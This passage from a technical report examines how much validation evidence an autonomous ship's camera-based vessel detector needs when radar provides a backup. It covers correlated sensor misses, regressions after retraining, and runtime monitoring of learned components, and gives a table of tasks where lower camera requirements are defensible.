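If the misses were known to be independent, about 200 encounters could replace 3,000. Without that knowledge, the developer could test the weaker premise with 59 large ships that the radar misses, but at a radar miss rate of 2%, collecting them would take about 3,000 encounters. Radar therefore lowers the detection rate required of the camera, but the evidence required for the ship as a whole stays about the same.

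In their safety guidance, *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) describe a process for deriving requirements for learned perception from the hazards of the whole system, but they acknowledge that it is not precise about the level of evidence a safety case needs.

Retraining can also make a detector miss objects it used to detect, even if it improves overall. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that separates normal internet traffic from attacks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test items rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it now got 784 items wrong that it had previously got right, and these made up nearly half of its errors. On a ship, a retrained camera detector could start to miss boats that the radar also misses, and the joint miss rate could rise even as the camera's own score improved.

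Developers can make retesting cheaper by keeping the camera recordings of every boat that the radar missed. They can then run each new version of the detector on these recordings without going back to sea. The recordings gradually become less useful as a test if the developers also use them to tune the detector.

### Diverse sensors or a better detector

Researchers connected with the University of York make a good case for using different types of sensor. In the university's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Simon Burton, a Bosch safety expert and York autonomy fellow, proposes running radar and cameras in parallel, with both learned and conventional software, provided that each channel's limitations are deeply understood. Molloy and McDermid also see significant benefits in diverse sensors, but warn that connected perception systems may have many common-mode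 failures, which they leave for further study. Their position supports fitting radar, but not reducing what the camera must do by a fixed amount.

Burton also suggests monitoring systems in service and giving the learned function more responsibility as evidence accumulates. A ferry could start at low speed, relying heavily on radar, and go faster only after its records showed that the camera found the boats the radar missed.

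Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, want engineers to treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while they run. They think trying to make the AI itself trustworthy is difficult and usually provides little credible assurance. But they accept that a guard for perception may need AI too, and call for AI-based checkers that are diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". By that standard, radar is a good check on whether the camera has missed a large ship in fog, but not a kayak.

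Jungbauer, at the naval electronics company TKMS Atlas Elektronik, instead proposes examining the detector itself. Explanation methods could show whether it recognises a ship by the hull or by the texture of the water, which could reveal weaknesses that radar would hide during testing. The ship could also widen its safety margins when the detector becomes less certain about an object, but this would not help with a boat that the detector misses completely.

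The main objection to radar credit is that it shifts the validation work to other parts of the system without reducing it. The developer has to measure the radar's misses for each type of boat and sea state, show how they relate to the camera's, and validate the fusion software. Showing that the correlation between the two sensors' misses is no more than 0.01 would take the 27,000 encounters estimated earlier, compared with about 3,000 for testing the camera alone.

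This objection is convincing if the aim is to save on testing. But a test of 3,000 encounters helps only if the camera can pass it, and a camera that finds 99.9% of vessels in all weather may be impossible to build. The better reason to add radar is that it may make the ship safer than any available camera could alone.

### Where a lower requirement is defensible

The table gives a judgement for each task, assuming that the radar works and the fusion software keeps its tracks.

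| Task | Conditions | Lower requirement for the camera? | Weaker evidence for the camera? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring range to a ship on radar | Most | Yes | Yes, if the fusion weights are right |
| Detecting large ships | Fog or darkness | Yes, substantially | Only with joint tests of camera and radar |
| Detecting large ships | Heavy rain | Some, especially with S-band radar | No |
| Detecting 10-metre boats | Calm water | Some | No |
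| Detecting kayaks and low wooden boats | Waves | Almost none | No |
| Recognising a vessel under sail | Any | No | No |

Range is the clearest case for accepting weaker evidence, as well as lower accuracy, from the camera detector. In the earlier example with correct weights, a camera range that was 175 m wrong moved the combined position by only 5 m. Even a serious flaw in the camera's range test would therefore do little harm while the radar had a track.

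For large ships in fog, AIS can strengthen the case for requiring less of the camera detector, but the ship should stop applying the part of the reduction that depends on AIS during satellite interference. The camera may still need a high detection rate at close range, where the ship has less time to recover from a radar miss.

For kayaks in waves, the developer has to show that the camera is nearly good enough by itself. If it isn't, the ship must slow down until both sensors can detect kayaks in time, keep a person on look-out, or avoid waters where people paddle.
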